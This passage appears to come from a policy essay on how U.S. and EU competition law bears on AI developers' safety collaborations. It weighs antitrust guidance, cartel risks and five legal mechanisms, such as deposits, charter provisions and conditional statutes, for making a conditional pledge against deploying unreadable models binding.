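Companies have had no general federal guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines as outdated, according to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). The agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports. Several comments asked for protection for AI safety work. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating the guidelines.

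Even the old guidelines would have offered little protection. The agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if its members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. They also gave some protection to joint research if at least three independent projects could compete with it. A legibility pledge works only if most of the leading developers join, so it would probably fail both tests.

In September, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin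 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, agrees with Altman that safety work need not wait for an exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports him saying that the company had already been discussing safety with two rivals for several weeks. This is compatible with Amodei's request for a waiver, because companies can cooperate in many ways without agreeing to slow down. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm article on Mondaq, distinguishes sharing technical warnings, such as newly found weaknesses in a model, from coordinating release dates or the pace of development. The agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was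 unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A conditional pledge goes well beyond sharing warnings, so Altman's remark does not show that OpenAI could safely sign one.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has the same limit. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. The bill could help developers warn one another about an unreadable model, but it would not let them agree not to build one.

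Most of the Chamber's respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One way to get guidance is to request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, said in September that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A group of developers could submit the full text of a legibility pledge before anyone signed it.

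A favourable letter would reduce the risk but not remove it. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Such letters also do not bind states or private plaintiffs, although a court may find the reasoning persuasive. Private litigation is already a danger. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow the technology.

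### Would the leading companies gain a cartel?

Ferguson compared the combination of regulation and an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning established companies would use it to keep challengers out. Lawmakers and smaller companies have raised the same concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

A legibility pledge could have this effect even if the companies that wrote it meant well. Suppose inspections and tests cost each signatory $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one with $40 million would spend 25 percent. The established companies might also set a depth cap that suited their own models but ruled out a newcomer's only product because it used an unusual design, such as one that revises whole blocks of text. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety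 threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can go on sale.

Alaga and Schuett recognize that competitors could also abuse the trigger. A leading company might falsely set off a pause to hold back its rivals, while a trailing one might do so to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and whistleblower protections, since the deception would require several teams to cooperate.

Supporters of a pledge can reply that a cartel makes money by keeping prices high, and companies that still set their own prices and release dates have less opportunity to do that. Signatories would also give up some protection from imitators, who can learn from a model's readable reasoning, so a company that wanted only to shut out newcomers could find a better way. But if a rule raises every large developer's costs at once, they can all pass the increase on to customers. The reply is therefore strongest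 for a rule that has a narrow purpose and costs little to follow, and much weaker for a general slowdown.

The drafters could reduce the danger by letting an independent body write the standard, admitting any company on equal terms, exempting small models and ending the rule after a few years unless members renewed it. Alaga and Schuett also advise members not to retaliate against outsiders. Following that advice would rule out a private agreement to deny outsiders chips or computing power, which earlier looked like a good way to discourage holdouts. A government could impose such measures by law.

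Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, objects that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. He is right if the monitorability tax is close to zero or customers reward safety enough to cover it, but not in the middle range of costs, where restraint pays only if companies adopt it together. One of the Chamber's respondents proposed a stronger alternative, that the government regulate frontier models in advance instead of leaving developers to agree on rules.

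### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect the same companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition and makes them void, so a signatory could not enforce one in court. Mayer Brown notes that the European Commission can also act against "concerted practices" and exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. Two developers that negotiated through public statements might therefore face more legal risk in Europe than in the United States.

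Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if the companies can show that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A modest legibility rule might qualify, particularly if customers valued being able to monitor the models they used.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The case shows that an agreement can break competition law even if it does not cover prices. The precedent would apply most directly if AI developers promised one another to delay an expensive safeguard. A legibility pledge differs because it would require developers to do more than the law does, whereas the carmakers' agreement held back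 safety and environmental technology.

### Five ways to bind a developer

Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break competition law, so that law also affects whether a pledge can be binding. Alaga and Schuett discuss contracts and legal requirements, but the rest of this comparison applies general American law to methods that developers have not yet tried using to make a pledge binding.

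| Device | Who could enforce it | How a developer or others could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts with an auditor | The auditor, by suing | The developer ends the contract, or breaks it and pays damages |
| Forfeitable deposit | The independent holder of the money | The developer gives up the deposit and carries on, or a court orders a refund |
| Provision in a company's charter | Its shareholders, by suing | The directors and shareholders amend the charter |
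| State law against false statements about safety policies | The state's attorney general | The developer openly changes its policy, or lawmakers change the law |
| Statute that takes effect when others legislate | A regulator or attorney general | Lawmakers repeal it, or a court strikes it down |

An auditor that discovers a breach may have little reason to sue a company that pays its fees. Rivals have a much stronger reason, and each contract could give them the right to sue. But that would make the separate contracts look more like a single agreement between competitors.

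Even a successful lawsuit might not stop the breach, since courts often award damages instead of ordering a company to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied closely to revenue and large enough to make breaking the contract prohibitively expensive, but American courts tend to reject penalties far greater than a reasonable estimate of the harm. The paper also proposes that cloud providers write the pause into their terms of service and cut off computing power to a developer that ignores it. This would stop the breach directly, but only if the developer rented its chips.

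With a deposit, nobody has to sue to collect the money. Each developer would pay into an account controlled by an independent agent and would lose its share if an assessor confirmed a breach. The deposit would have to be large. If an unreadable model earned a developer an extra $200 million a month and stayed hidden for six months, the developer would gain $1.2 billion. If assessors caught half of breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $2.4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average.

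A company willing to deposit that much money would show that it took the pledge seriously, unlike one that only made a public offer. But a developer might accept losing its deposit in exchange for a decisive lead. It could also ask a court to return the money, arguing that the forfeit was an excessive penalty or that the pledge was illegal. Forfeited money should not go to rivals, because they would then profit from accusing one another.

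A corporate charter is the legal document that sets a company's basic rules (OpenAI's Charter is a different kind of document). Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets a charter provision depend on outside facts if the provision clearly states how those facts affect it. A company could therefore use its corporate charter to bar itself from deploying unreadable models for as long as named rivals had the same provision in theirs.

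The company's managers could not remove the provision without shareholder approval. That would be weak protection at a company such as Meta, where the chief executive controls most of the votes. Shareholders who expected to profit from a breach would also have no reason to sue. A stronger provision would give an independent trustee a special share with a veto over any amendment, although investors might be reluctant to accept it.

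California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act offers a more modest form of enforcement. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that included a depth cap in its framework and then exceeded it while claiming to comply could break this law even if it had no agreement with a rival.

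The developer could still change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes secret breaches but not open withdrawal. This suits a conditional pledge reasonably well, because rivals mainly need to know when a competitor's restraint has ended so that they can respond. But the fine is trivial for a company that could gain billions, and the attorney general would first have to discover the breach.

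A legislature could write the condition into a statute, which would take effect only when others legislated too. California could pass a legibility rule that applied once certain other states had passed the same rule, much as the popular-vote compact takes effect once states with enough electoral votes join. Congress could make a rule depend on the president certifying that China had adopted and begun to enforce one. Companies that obeyed the statute would not be conspiring with one another, so Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, though also the least likely in the near term.

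The lawmakers would have to define the trigger more carefully than the EU defined "comparable" climate targets. They could attach the exact rule that other governments had to adopt and name an official to decide whether those governments had adopted it. They would also need to specify what happens if another government repeals its rule. Ending the restriction immediately would protect companies from being restricted alone, while waiting six months would leave time to negotiate. A state law would face further risks, since Congress could override it and companies could challenge it for burdening trade between states.

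American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition between them. The five developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a rule that they could not safely agree to among themselves.
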